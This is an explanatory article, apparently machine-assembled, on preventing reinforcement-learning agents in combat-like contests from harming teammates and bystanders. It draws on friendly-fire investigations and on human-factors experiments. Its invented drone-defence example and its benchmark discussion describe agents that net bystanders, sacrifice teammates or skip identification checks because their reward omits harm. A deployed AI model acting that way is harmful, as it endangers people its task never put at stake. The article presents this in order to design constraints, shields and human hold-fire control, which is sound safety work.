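# Preventing learned agents from harming teammates and bystanders in contests with opponents

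## What harm to teammates and bystanders means for a learned agent

A learned agent is a computer program that chooses its actions by a rule it acquired in training, rather than by rules a programmer wrote. Researchers have trained such agents to play football, fly simulated combat aircraft and win team battles in video games. In contests like these, the agent has opponents to beat, but it usually has teammates too, and there may be bystanders. It can harm teammates and bystanders while doing very well at the contest, so improving its play does not necessarily make it safer.

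An opponent is an agent, person or vehicle that the learned agent's side is trying to beat. A teammate is one on the agent's own side, and a bystander is a person, vehicle or system in the environment that belongs to neither side. These terms describe what something is, whether or not the agent knows it. A contact is something the sensors have detected, whose identity may be unknown. Military usage combines what something is with what is known about it. In the US Department of Defense's *DOD Dictionary of Military and Associated Terms* (2021), "friendly" means a contact that someone has positively identified as a friend. A teammate whose radio has failed is therefore not "friendly" in the dictionary's sense, though it is still a teammate and needs protection more than before. The dictionary calls the process of identifying contacts combat identification, and the identification must be good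 enough to support a decision to engage.

### Friendly fire and collateral damage

Friendly fire is an attack on one's own side by a force that meant to hit an opponent. The official US definition, in the Department of Defense's *Mishap Notification, Investigation, Reporting, and Record Keeping* (2011), covers people whom US or friendly forces kill or wound "mistakenly or accidentally" while fighting an enemy, or while firing at what they take for one. It includes contractors and aid organisation volunteers who accompany the force, as well as soldiers. Damage to equipment counts even if nobody is hurt. A shot at a teammate that misses counts instead as a near miss, an event that would have done harm "under slightly different circumstances". This category is useful for learned agents because a simulator can log every near miss, and there will usually be more near misses than hits.

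Collateral damage is unintentional or incidental harm to people or objects that are not lawful military targets. It differs from friendly fire in that the victims are bystanders rather than teammates. Read literally, the dictionary definition covers two causes of harm. A force may mistake a bystander for an opponent and aim at it, or it may aim at the right target and hit a bystander as well. Better identification would prevent only the first, so the cause of a harm matters as much as the identity of the victim.

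On 6 December 2026 the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, announced that the department would replace "friendly fire" with "incorrect targeting". His reason, quoted in Xinhua's *U.S. F-16 jet downed after being mistakenly targeted* (2026), was that there is nothing friendly about it. *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'* (Slayton, 2026) reports that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used the new phrase that same day to explain the loss of an F-16. The new phrase describes the error rather than the victim, so it would fit an attack on a misidentified bystander equally well. It fits badly when a force chose the right target and the effect reached a teammate nearby. Investigations and research from before the change use "friendly fire".

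Both phrases describe a mistake and imply that whoever fired would have held fire had they known who would be hit. That assumption hardly needs stating for a human pilot, but it does for a learned agent, because whether the agent holds fire on a contact it has correctly identified as a teammate depends on what its training rewarded.

### How an agent learns to win

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and score. The agent observes its situation, acts, and receives a number, the reward. Over many repetitions an algorithm adjusts the agent's policy, the rule that turns observations into actions, so that actions leading to high totals become more likely. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, state the objective of agent $i$ as making this quantity as large as possible:

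$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_i}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\, r_{i,t}\right]$$

Here $r_{i,t}$ is the reward that agent $i$ receives at time step $t$, $\pi_i$ is its policy, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all random outcomes. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. An event that changes none of these rewards does not change the value of the formula, however harmful it is.

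The standard model for several agents acting in the same changing environment is a Markov game. It specifies the possible states of the environment, the actions available to each agent, the probability of each next state once all of them have acted, and a separate reward for each agent. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and the agents' actions. The agents seldom see the full state. Under partial observability, each receives only its own observation, such as what its sensors can detect plus some reports from teammates. Two teammates can therefore have different beliefs about the current state, and both can be wrong.

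Training also requires opponents for millions of games. These usually come from self-play, in which an agent trains against copies or past versions of itself, so its opponents improve as it does. Hawili, Altmann and colleagues (2026) used self-play in *MARL-BattleGrounds*, a benchmark in which two teams of five fight on a small map with obstacles. Their learned teams played 60% of their training games against their current selves, 20% against recent saved copies, and the rest against fixed models and scripted opponents.

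Self-play can supply any number of opponents and teammates, but training includes bystanders only if a designer adds them. The team battles of Hawili and colleagues have none. Their game is partially observable because walls and distance hide other fighters, but every fighter in view is correctly labeled as an ally or an enemy. An agent can therefore become very good at such a game without ever having to work out who it is looking at.

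### The site-defence example

An invented simulation can illustrate this with numbers. Four agents guard a site against intruding drones, which they disable with nets. Friendly drones cross the same airspace on their way back to base, and neutral drones pass through for unrelated reasons. The intruders are opponents, and the neutral drones are bystanders. Each agent's teammates are the other three agents and the friendly drones. In the normal case, 60% of contacts are intruders, 30% are friendly and 10% are neutral.

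In a Markov game model of this problem, the state includes the true position, course and identity of every drone. An agent observes only a sensor track and perhaps a reply to an identification signal. At each step, it can keep watching a contact or launch a net at it. The net may miss, and a drone caught in one falls on whatever is below, so even a correct decision can cause harm on the ground.

### Why winning alone protects no one

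Suppose that the agents' only reward is one point for each intruder they stop and, for simplicity, that they have unlimited nets which never miss. The table shows what three policies would score over 100 contacts in the normal case. The figures for the cautious policy are made up, but any policy that sometimes waits too long would show the same pattern.

| Policy | Intruders stopped | Friendly drones netted | Neutral drones netted | Reward |
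|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net every contact | 60 | 30 | 10 | 60 |
| Net intruders only, with perfect identification | 60 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Wait when identity is in doubt | 54 | 1 | 1 | 54 |

A policy that nets everything scores the same as one that nets only intruders, so training doesn't favor either. The cautious policy scores lowest, although a responsible operator with imperfect sensors would want it. A reward that leaves out harm to bystanders therefore favors policies that net them whenever sparing them means missing even one intruder.

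This problem is well known in AI safety in a more general form. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) give the example of a robot that has to move a box from one point to another. An objective that concerns only the box implicitly gives no value to a vase in the robot's way. They built a small grid environment to show this effect. The agent gains 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 for every step, but taking the quick route means pushing an object to where the agent cannot move it back. A second score, hidden from the agent, deducts a further 5 or 10 points for that damage. The researchers tested two learning algorithms on their set of environments. Both became good at earning the visible reward but did poorly on hidden scores of this kind, as the researchers had expected, because nothing in the algorithms addressed what the reward left out.

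Leike and colleagues call this a specification problem, meaning that the reward differs from what the designer wants. They contrast it with a robustness problem, where the reward is right but the agent still fails to do well by it. Either problem can cause harm in the site-defence example. An agent may net a neutral drone because the reward gives it no reason to spare the drone, in which case even perfect sensors would not make the agent less dangerous. It may also net the drone because it mistakes it for an intruder, which can happen even with a perfect reward.

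If nets are scarce, training will somewhat discourage the agent from using them on neutral drones, because a net used on one won't be available for the next intruder. But this protects the drones only as a side effect of saving nets, so the protection disappears when nets are plentiful and at the end of an episode, when leftover nets are worthless.

A teammate is better protected than a bystander because a living teammate can raise the score. Suppose each friendly drone that gets home goes out again, and its sightings let the agents stop 0.2 more intruders on average. Sparing it is then worth 0.2 points. That is enough for the agents to leave it alone when nothing else is at stake, but they would still sacrifice up to four friendly drones to stop one intruder. If the help comes 100 steps later, discounting at 0.99 cuts its value to about 0.07 points, and the agents would sacrifice up to thirteen.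 These limits follow from the reward, not from a designer's decision about how many drones an intruder is worth.

The official reward in the benchmark of Hawili and colleagues depends only on the result: 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, paid at the end. A team's expected reward is therefore its win rate minus its loss rate, and a teammate's death affects it only by changing the chances of winning or losing. That effect is often reason enough to keep teammates alive. Across the nine teams in the benchmark's first tournament, higher-rated teams tended to have fewer deaths (a rank correlation of −0.83 between deaths and rating). But this is weaker evidence than it seems that the aim of winning protects teammates, because the researchers treat the finding as exploratory and had given the learned teams extra training rewards, including a deduction for deaths.

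The same benchmark includes endgame puzzles in which a team must win a nearly lost position within five to ten moves. "Strategic sacrifice" is one of the ten team skills the puzzles test. In one puzzle, a healer close to death spends every heal on a comrade, who then serves as bait for an enemy's charge. The designers worked out these winning lines by hand, and none of the learned teams solved a puzzle, so this is no evidence that current agents discover such sacrifices. The puzzles do show that the objective rewards them, because with only a few moves left a teammate has no future in which to be useful. Hawili and colleagues themselves note that a winning line may take risks that would be poor earlier in a game. Such sacrifices are good play in a game, but a designer has to rule out the same reasoning where the teammate is a person or an expensive aircraft.

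Any care for teammates that develops in self-play may also be limited to familiar teammates. Hawili and colleagues took their strongest team and replaced one member at a time with an agent that had learned by a different method. Of 25 such strangers, 24 made the team's results worse, by 0.8 to 7.2 points per game. The other four members hardly changed where they stood. Of the 20 strangers the team's healer could heal, 19 received less healing, relative to the damage they took, than the agents they replaced. A friendly drone that is a new model or has a human pilot would be a stranger in this sense to agents trained only with copies of themselves.

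The obvious fix is to add a penalty for harm, but this has a drawback. In simulated air combat, *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports less friendly fire but more draws under such a penalty, and favours the reward that accepts the risk of friendly fire. Avoiding all risk is no better, because agents that never launch a net harm nobody but let all 60 intruders through.

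Prevention has to find a defensible place between those extremes, and the order of the work matters. It starts with the causes of harm that investigators have found in past incidents, because a safeguard that addresses no real cause is wasted effort. Designers then decide how sure an agent must be before it launches, given how much harm a mistake would do. With that rule they can write the constraint, which gives each harm a score and limits the total. Training comes next because it needs the constraint as its target. A trained policy stays within the limit only on average, so designers add a shield, a component that blocks individual harmful actions. The design also has to allow for opponents who may learn to exploit the agents' restraint, for instance by flying like a neutral drone. People must be able to supervise the agents and order them to hold fire, even over a poor radio link. Testing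 begins before the agents enter service and continues for as long as they are in use.

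## List the causes from investigations of past incidents

Armed forces have investigated friendly fire for decades, and their reports are the best evidence of what a safeguard has to prevent. In the well-documented incidents people, not learned agents, decided to fire. But those people had the same task of telling opponents from everyone else on imperfect information, and many of the failures lay in equipment, messages and rules that a learned agent would also depend on. Six causes recur:

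- **misidentification**: the shooter takes a teammate or bystander for an opponent
- **degraded sensing**: identity or position data are missing, late or wrong
- **lost shared picture**: members of one side hold different beliefs about who is where and doing what
- **time pressure**: the decision is due before anyone can resolve the doubt
- **rule gap**: the rules do not cover the case, conflict, or never reached the people who needed them
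- **spillover**: the shooter identifies the target correctly, but the effect reaches others

### How often friendly fire happens

Friendly fire killed 35 of the 148 Americans who died in combat in the 1991 Gulf War. This share, 24%, seemed extraordinary because military writers had long put the usual figure at 2%. *Who Goes There* (1993), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment for the US Congress, compared the 2% with the few wartime surveys that had recorded the cause of each casualty in detail, and all of them gave much higher figures. James Hopkins, a battalion doctor in the Second World War, examined his unit's wounded and interviewed the men after each action. He attributed 16% of deaths and 19% of wounds to the unit's own side, or 13% and 14% excluding weapon accidents. Autopsies of about a hundred men killed on the Pacific island of Bougainville gave a figure of 24%. In Vietnam,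 11% of US casualties came from four types of weapon that almost certainly only the Americans and their allies had. These surveys covered only some units in some campaigns, but the study concluded that 15 to 20% may be normal.

The percentage is a poor measure of how dangerous a force is to itself, because it also depends on how many people the enemy kills. If friendly fire kills $f$ people and the enemy kills $e$, the share is

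$$\frac{f}{f+e}$$

In the Gulf War $f$ was 35 and $e$ was 113. Had the enemy killed 1,715 Americans, the same 35 deaths would have been 2% of the total. So when a force gets better at protecting itself from the enemy, its friendly-fire percentage rises even if its own shooting is no worse. Some analysts prefer to compare friendly-fire deaths with enemy deaths, which gives well under 1% for the Gulf War, but that figure falls whenever the force kills more of the enemy.

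Harm per encounter is the more useful figure for a learned agent. In the site-defence example, the cautious policy netted one of the 30 friendly drones it met, or 3.3%. That mistake was 1.8% of its 56 successful nets, but this share would fall if more intruders arrived, even if the agents treated friendly drones no differently.

Friendly fire also goes unnoticed unless it leaves a trace. After a night battle off Guadalcanal in 1942, the crew of the cruiser Atlanta found 19 shell hits stained with green dye, the colour that another American cruiser used to spot its own shots. In the Gulf War, depleted uranium shells left a detectable residue. The Iraqis had no such shells, so residue on an American vehicle pointed to friendly fire, and tests for it revealed more cases than people had suspected. Part of the rise from 2% to 24% therefore comes from better detection.

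### The USS Gettysburg shootdown

Shortly before midnight GMT on 21 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired on two American F/A-18 fighters returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. One crew ejected just before a missile destroyed their jet, and the other jet escaped. The Navy published a redacted investigation a year later. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) summarizes the official causes as too little joint training, a lack of "forceful backup" (crew members who challenge a doubtful decision), and poor cohesion across the group of ships. The detailed chronology adds failing equipment and a mistaken belief about who was in the air.

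1. The Gettysburg directed air defence for the whole group, but it had operated with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. Officers on the carrier controlled the defending fighters. *Lost shared picture.*
2. The group was about to strike Houthi forces in Yemen. Shukla (2026), in *Anatomy of a Fratricide*, notes that the cruiser's crew had only a couple of slides from the briefing. The slides left out the plan for the defending fighters and the ranges at which ships and fighters would hand over targets. *Rule gap.*
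3. The cruiser's identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which sends a radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, had averaged eleven faults a day over the past week. It failed five more times in the last five hours, and the crew did not report those failures to the group. *Degraded sensing*, then *lost shared picture*.
4. Link 16, the data network on which ships and aircraft share their positions, went down from about 18:00 until just after 21:00, as Air Force Times reports from the investigation. *Degraded sensing.*
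5. The Houthis answered the strikes sooner than expected, with drones and missiles. Commanders re-tasked strike jets to defend the ships, which surprised the Gettysburg's captain, who called his superiors to voice concern. *Time pressure* and *lost shared picture*.
6. The strike jets had landed by 21:51, and observers on the Gettysburg believed that every friendly aircraft was back. In fact two fighter patrols, some refuelling jets and a radar plane were still flying. *Lost shared picture.*
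7. As the last jets were returning, a new watch took over on the cruiser without learning of the IFF fault, according to The Washington Times (2025). The ship had also reduced its radar coverage so that its helicopter could land, and the radar plane overhead was having radar trouble of its own. *Degraded sensing* and *lost shared picture*.
8. At 23:23 the cruiser detected two contacts. The crew tagged them "unknown" rather than "friendly" and took them for anti-ship cruise missiles. *Misidentification.*
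9. About a minute later the captain fired in self-defence at the leading jet, which had already checked in with the carrier to land. Some 40 seconds after that, the cruiser fired at the other jet, and the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind it. The cruiser's own helicopter was close by, and nobody had warned its crew. *Misidentification*, with a near miss by *spillover*.
10. A voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." For almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement, the battle watch captain, who could have countermanded it, gave no order to break off the engagement, hold fire or cease fire. *Lost shared picture* and *rule gap*.

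The tag "unknown" in step 8 accurately described what the crew knew. The crew mistakenly treated unknown as hostile because they held two false beliefs. They believed every friendly aircraft had landed, so anything still flying towards the ship was probably an enemy. They also believed the IFF equipment worked, so an aircraft that didn't answer was probably an enemy too. The second belief was especially dangerous because broken IFF equipment gets no answer even from friendly aircraft. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* reports that investigators criticised the crew for relying too heavily on the accuracy of the ship's technology.

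The five minutes without an order show a different weakness. The group worked by "command by negation", under which a subordinate commander acts as he sees fit unless a superior objects, so silence counts as permission. Shukla argues that this suits a force whose systems all work, and that known faults in IFF and data links called for tighter control. The timing supports him, because a superior who noticed the mistake at the first launch had only that missile's short flight to order the cruiser to break off the attack, and about 40 seconds to stop the second launch. Most of the five minutes came after both launches, but they still mattered because the cruiser was tracking a third friendly jet as a target, though it did not fire.

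It is harder to judge how far time pressure explains the shootdown. The investigators, quoted in Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*, found that watchstanders across the group "possessed sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident". The people in the cruiser's control room had only a minute or two between detection and launch, but other people had known for hours which aircraft were still in the air. The final decision was hurried largely because nobody had settled that question during the calmer period beforehand.

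### Black Hawks, Kuwait and Hormuz

An earlier shootdown suggests that such mistakes can happen without haste. On 14 April 1994, two American F-15 fighters shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review of the Air Force's investigation by Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office, describes what happened. The crew of an AWACS, an aircraft that monitors and directs air traffic, knew that the Black Hawks were in the area, but the fighter pilots did not. The pilots picked up two helicopters on radar, queried them electronically, got no usable answer and reported this twice to the AWACS, whose crew did not mention the Black Hawks. Each pilot then made one visual pass, too fast and from too far away to have much chance of seeing the markings. The lead pilot mistook the helicopters for Iraqi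 Hinds. The other pilot could not positively identify them but did not tell the lead pilot.

Four of the six causes are well established in this incident. Identity data were missing, the two crews understood the situation differently, and the pilots misidentified what they saw. There was also a rule gap, because the task force had not given its units clear guidance or integrated Army helicopter flights with Air Force operations. There was no time pressure. Officials told GAO that the helicopters threatened nobody and that the airspace rules were meant to slow such encounters down.

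In both shootdowns, someone on the same side had the information that would have prevented the attack. Better sensors for the shooter would have been one remedy, but over Iraq a single message from the AWACS would have been enough. One later correction was to add Black Hawk flight times to the daily list of air missions.

Much less is known about two cases from 2026. In March the United States lost three F-15E fighters over Kuwait. Valduga (2026), in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*, cites Congressional Research Service data that attribute all three losses to friendly fire, and sources quoted in CBS News' *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down* say Kuwaiti forces were responsible. This establishes which side fired, but not why. The forces may have lost their shared picture of which aircraft were friendly, since allies may have difficulty sharing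 identification codes and flight plans, but this is only a guess.

The full investigation into the F-16 that went down near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026 is at an even earlier stage. *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz* (Pitas and Lang, 2026) reports US Central Command's preliminary assessment that the pilot ejected because of "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft, after Iranian forces had launched drones and missiles. Slayton adds that it is unclear whether anything hit the F-16 directly. The setting resembles the Gettysburg's, with friendly jets in the air during a missile and drone attack, but the causes may not be the same. Until the investigators report their findings, the case should be counted as an incident with no cause assigned.

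### When the victims are bystanders

While fighting small Iranian boats on 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The Navy's inquiry, under Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the crew's accounts with data recorded by the ship's combat system. The airliner had been climbing and sending a civilian identification code, but crew members had reported a descending aircraft and a code they associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. Fogarty concluded that stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of data may have played a major role.

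The sensors on the Vincennes were working, and the correct altitude was available in the control room, but the people there passed each other a wrong one. One cause was therefore a lost shared picture within a single ship. Time pressure was another, since only about seven minutes separated the airliner's take-off from the missile launch. A third was a rule gap specific to bystanders. The International Civil Aviation Organization's inquiry noted that American warships in the area could not listen to civil air traffic control frequencies, apart from the emergency channel. Identification systems such as military IFF are arranged among teammates, so they can prove that a contact is a friend but cannot distinguish an airliner from an enemy.

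On 1 April 2024, Israeli drones struck three World Central Kitchen cars in Gaza, one after another, and killed seven aid workers. The Israeli military's inquiry, published within days, found that the aid organisation had coordinated the convoy's movements with the military, but the details had not reached the unit operating the drones. Officers believed that Hamas gunmen were in the cars, and the strikes broke the military's own procedures. The cars carried the organisation's logo, but it was not visible to the drone's camera at night. The immediate cause was misidentification, and poor communication within the military and the camera's limited view at night contributed to it.

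The share of bystander harm attributed to misidentification rather than spillover depends heavily on who investigates. Azmat Khan's investigation for the New York Times, *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes* (2021), examined more than 1,300 Pentagon assessments of reported civilian casualties, mostly in Iraq and Syria. Misidentification was listed as a factor in only 4% of the cases in the Pentagon's records. At the sites that the newspaper's reporters visited, it was a major factor in 17% of incidents, which accounted for nearly a third of the deaths and injuries. Those sites were not a random sample, but visits can reveal that a person whom the military recorded as an enemy may have been a civilian, which a review of strike video often cannot. The remaining cases include people whom nobody had detected near a valid target, so not all of them are simple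 spillover.

### Classifications of causes

Researchers have proposed several ways to sort the causes of friendly fire. The US Army's 1992 lessons-learned report, *Fratricide: Reducing Self-Inflicted Losses*, sorts them by the military task that failed, such as navigation, control of fire, identification or reporting. Wilson, Salas and colleagues (2007), in *Errors in the Heat of Battle*, sort them by failures of teamwork in communication, coordination and cooperation. When these break down, team members no longer share an understanding of the situation. Rafferty, Stanton and Walker (2010), in *The Famous Five Factors in Teamwork*, keep those three and add two that concern what people think: situation awareness (a person's grasp of what is going on) and schemata (mental templates, built from experience, that lead people to expect certain things).

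The schemes disagree most clearly about misidentification. The Army's scheme treats it as a cause, just like a navigation error. The teamwork researchers treat it more as a result, the point at which an earlier breakdown becomes visible. The Gettysburg's crew believed that all friendly aircraft had landed. The Army would classify this as a reporting failure, Wilson and colleagues as a communication failure, and Rafferty and colleagues as partly a problem of schemata, since the crew saw what they expected to see. The teamwork schemes also have no category that easily fits a broken IFF set. All three schemes concern friendly fire, so they are little help in explaining harm to bystanders.

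These disagreements also affect counts of causes. The Office of Technology Assessment reproduces Army figures that attribute 45% of 58 direct-fire incidents in three wars to coordination problems, 26% to misidentification and 19% to inexperience, with the rest unknown. These figures assign each incident a single cause, but most real incidents have several, so the figures don't show that misidentification is a smaller problem than coordination. For example, a gunner may aim at a friendly tank because he is lost, but he fires only because he also fails to recognise it.

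It is more practical to classify incidents by the information that would have prevented them. The Army's National Training Center in California runs mock battles in which lasers record every hit. A RAND study of 83 of these battles found 18 cases of friendly fire. In half of them, the shooter only needed to know where a neighbouring unit was. In a third, the shooter needed to know the position of a single stray vehicle. In the remaining sixth, friend and enemy were close together, and an identification device was the only sure remedy. Terrain affects these proportions. Preliminary data from a smaller training area in Germany, where hills make it easy to keep one's bearings, suggested that misidentification mattered more there than disorientation.

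Remedies can also overlap. In one computer simulation of land combat, friendly fire disappeared when all units had perfect knowledge of the tactical situation, and also when they had perfect identification instead. Each remedy alone prevented 100% of the incidents, so such percentages do not divide a problem into separate parts. Breaking any one link in a chain of errors can be enough to prevent an incident. Designers can therefore best use the six causes as a list of places to intervene, without deciding which was the "real" one.

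### Hindsight and selection in incident reports

Once investigators know that two contacts were friendly jets, the signs that the jets were friendly stand out, and the contrary signs look like noise. The Gettysburg investigation concluded that the captain's decision was wrong given all the information available to him. That is a fair standard for a commander, but it does not show how easy it was for the crew to find the relevant facts among everything else in front of them that night.

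Investigations also have purposes other than finding causes. The Air Force board that investigated the Black Hawk shootdown had 42 days, and its main task was to preserve evidence for legal claims and discipline. GAO found that the board's report did not discuss the fighter pilots' duty to report unknown aircraft to a senior officer aboard the AWACS, and that it repeated inaccurate testimony that this officer could not have stopped the attack. The board's president blamed the helicopters' missing electronic reply on a wrong code. A later analysis could not explain the missing reply, but indicated that the fighters should have received an answer to some of their queries whatever the code. Fixing only the codes would have left the unexplained fault in place. GAO's *Investigation of a U.S. Army Fratricide Incident* found that the Army's first investigating officer had not been thorough, and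 that neither he nor his successor tried to resolve conflicting accounts of warning shots and return fire.

A deeper problem is selection, because investigators study incidents and seldom study the times when the same conditions did no harm. The Gettysburg's IFF equipment had dozens of faults in the week before the shootdown, and the ship shot down no friendly aircraft on those days. Incident reports can show how common a condition was among incidents, but they almost never show how common it was among all engagements. Suppose that sensing was degraded in 80% of friendly-fire incidents. If it was also degraded in 80% of all engagements, the figure gives no reason to think that degraded sensing raises the risk. If it was degraded in only 20% of all engagements, an engagement with degraded sensing is 16 times as likely to end in friendly fire as one without.

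Incident investigations remain good evidence that a cause is possible and of how it works, because a careful chronology can trace the path from a failed radio link to a missile launch. They are poor evidence of how much each cause contributes overall. Laboratory experiments can vary one condition at a time. The designers of a learned agent can also rerun the same encounter thousands of times, with the identification friend or foe (IFF) system working and with it broken, and compare the results, which no inquiry into human beings can do.

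### The six causes in a learned agent

Misidentification appears in almost every case above, and it does not require a close resemblance. In 1941, British torpedo aircraft searching for the German battleship Bismarck attacked the British cruiser Sheffield, which looked nothing like it, because the crews expected to find the Bismarck. A learned agent's expectations come from the statistics of its training. If friendly drones in the simulator always return along the same two routes, the agent may learn to recognise the route instead of the drone. If it does, it will net a friendly drone that returns by a third route because its battery is low, and its confidence may be high.

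The evidence for degraded sensing is strong in the Gettysburg case and reasonably good for the Black Hawks, where nobody has explained the missing reply. An agent is more vulnerable to it than a person in one respect. A sailor who hears that the IFF set has been failing all week can discount its silence, but an agent can do so only if its designers give it an input for the health of its equipment and often break that equipment in training. If every friendly drone in the simulator answers every query, silence in training always means an intruder. On the day the receiver fails, all 30 friendly drones in a hundred contacts will look like intruders.

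The loss of a shared picture of the situation is perhaps the cause with the broadest support. The evidence includes the Training Center's data and the separate control of fighters and missiles on the night of the Gettysburg shootdown. Shukla points to the same lack of communication when an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado in 2003. In the site-defence team, one agent may see a friendly drone take off while another doesn't, so a single dropped message leaves the second agent with a contact it can't explain. Agents that trained together may also rely on habits instead of messages. They may never report a returning drone because their usual partners always work out what it is, which fails as soon as a different agent joins the team.

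Time pressure has the weakest support of the six as an independent cause. It was present on the Vincennes, but the fighter pilots over Iraq had no need to hurry, and the Office of Technology Assessment notes that in many Gulf War incidents the shooter was in no imminent danger. The shooters in these cases all felt urgency, and a discounted reward can similarly push an agent to act quickly even when there is no threat. With a discount factor of 0.99, a point earned ten steps later is worth about 0.90 points now. An agent that is certain to stop the intruder either way still loses about a tenth of its reward by taking ten steps to check, so training will teach it not to check unless mistakes reduce its reward.

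Rule gaps were present in most of the well-documented cases, from the missing slides on the Gettysburg to the helicopter flights that nobody had fitted into the air plan over Iraq. A learned agent's reward largely takes the place of doctrine, so anything the reward omits is a rule gap. The agent in the site-defence example that nets a drone it has correctly identified as neutral has such a gap. People rarely fire knowingly on their own side, but in Sicily in 1943, American tank crews recognised the American planes that were attacking them, signalled with yellow smoke, and finally shot one down in self-defence. A designer has to decide in advance what the agents should do if a malfunctioning friendly drone flies straight at the site, because otherwise their response will be whatever training happens to produce.

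Spillover is the only cause that perfect identification would not reduce. In the Gulf War, an American missile that homes in on radar signals lost track of its Iraqi target and locked on to an American radar nearby. A photograph from 1944 shows an American bomber losing part of its tail to bombs from another bomber above it. In the site-defence example, people underneath a netted intruder are at risk. An agent that observes only the sky cannot learn which launches are safe for them, even if its designers penalise every injury, so its inputs must include the positions of people on the ground.

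## Decide when an uncertain identification may be acted on

In most of these incidents, the shooter did not know what the target was. Better identification could help prevent those errors, but in laboratory experiments people also shoot at targets they can recognise as friends. A learned agent can fail in both ways, and the two failures need different remedies.

### Not knowing and not stopping

In *Perceptual decoupling in the sustained attention to response task is unlikely*, Bedi, Russell and Helton (2024) used a simple task to separate failing to recognise a target from failing to hold back a habitual response. A digit from 1 to 9 flashed for a twentieth of a second, and a pattern then covered it to prevent an after-image. Some of the 78 volunteers had to press a button for every digit except 3, and they wrongly pressed for 38% of the 3s. Others had to press only for a 3, and they missed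 about 6% of them. The 3 looked the same in both tasks, so people could evidently recognise it, but they failed on it over six times as often when pressing had become a habit.

Other volunteers did the same tasks but had to wait until 450 milliseconds after the digit appeared before pressing. Wrongful presses fell from 38% to 26%, although the digit had long gone and the wait gave nobody a better look at it. To interpret this, the researchers used signal detection theory, which separates the ability to tell two things apart from the readiness to respond. If $H$ is the share of proper targets that a person responds to and $F$ is the share of other items that the person wrongly responds to, then

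$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(H) + z(F)\right]$$

where $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. A higher $d'$ means better discrimination, and a higher $c$ means more caution. The delay made people more cautious without measurably changing their discrimination. The comparison between the two tasks is less clean, because $d'$ was also higher when pressing was rare. And the delay prevented only about a third of the errors, so a short pause is a partial remedy at best.

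The same thing happens with guns. Wilson, Head and Helton (2013), in *Friendly Fire in a Simulated Firearms Task*, gave 13 adults a laser gun and had them watch a doorway about six metres away. Every four seconds an assistant in a balaclava stepped into view for a second and a half, also aiming a gun. A cap worn backwards marked an enemy, and one worn forwards a friend. Each round had 180 appearances. When 89% of the figures were enemies, the participants shot 33% of the friends, or about 7 of 20. When 11% were enemies, they shot 1% of the friends, or one or two of 160. They hardly ever failed to shoot an enemy in either round, and those who shot faster also shot more friends.

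It is less clear how common enemies must be before this happens. In Wilson, Finkbeiner and colleagues' *Friendly Fire and the Proportion of Friends to Foes* (2014), students searched a building floor where 11%, 50% or 89% of the people were enemies. Errors differed little between 11% and 50% but were much more frequent at 89%, though only seven students' results counted. In a larger experiment, Wilson, Finkbeiner and colleagues' *Go-stimuli proportion influences response strategy in a sustained attention to response task* (2016), 28 participants with usable results pressed a key for one picture of a military robot and held back for another. Errors rose as the "press" picture became more common, and when it made up 95% of the pictures, people held back only about 30% of the times they should have. The researchers suspect a tipping point between 65% and 80%, but a steady rise also explains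 much of the pattern.

These participants were mostly students with nothing at stake. *Examining cognition in action* reports that laboratory tests of attentional control predict how soldiers perform in augmented-reality combat drills. This makes the simple tasks more credible as models, but it doesn't show that soldiers would make as many errors as students.

A briefing can also create expectations. Bryant (2009), in *Combat Identification (15au)*, summarises a Canadian research programme in which 28 reservists patrolled a simulated village. When the instructions warned of a general threat, the reservists mistook friendly and neutral figures for enemies somewhat more often, but did not get significantly better at spotting real enemies. Greitzer and Andrews (2008), in *Training Strategies to Mitigate Expectancy-Induced Response Bias in Combat Identification*, argue from earlier research that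 stress narrows attention, so that soldiers "start looking for reasons to fire instead of reasons not to fire". They ran no experiment themselves, and evidence on the related effect of mental load is mixed. Edgar (2020), in *Real life does not always get in the way*, describes one study in which an extra memory task left friendly fire unchanged but made people worse at hitting real targets. In another study, the same task increased wrongful responses.

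### How people use imperfect identification aids

Identification aids help when users don't know who a target is, but users then have to judge how far to trust the aids. Bryant describes an infantry version of IFF in which a device on a soldier's rifle sends a laser query and a device on a friendly soldier's helmet answers. As with aircraft, a target that doesn't answer may or may not be an enemy.

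Bryant reports experiments in which Wang, Jamieson and Hollands tested how people handle this ambiguity. They calculated how ready participants should be to shoot, given the proportion of enemies and the payoffs for hits and mistakes, and compared this with what participants did. Participants were poor at estimating the aid's reliability on their own. Those who trusted it more relied on it more, whether or not that trust was justified. When told its true reliability, they relied on it appropriately. In another experiment, a symbol that faded as the aid became less reliable helped people tell friends from enemies.

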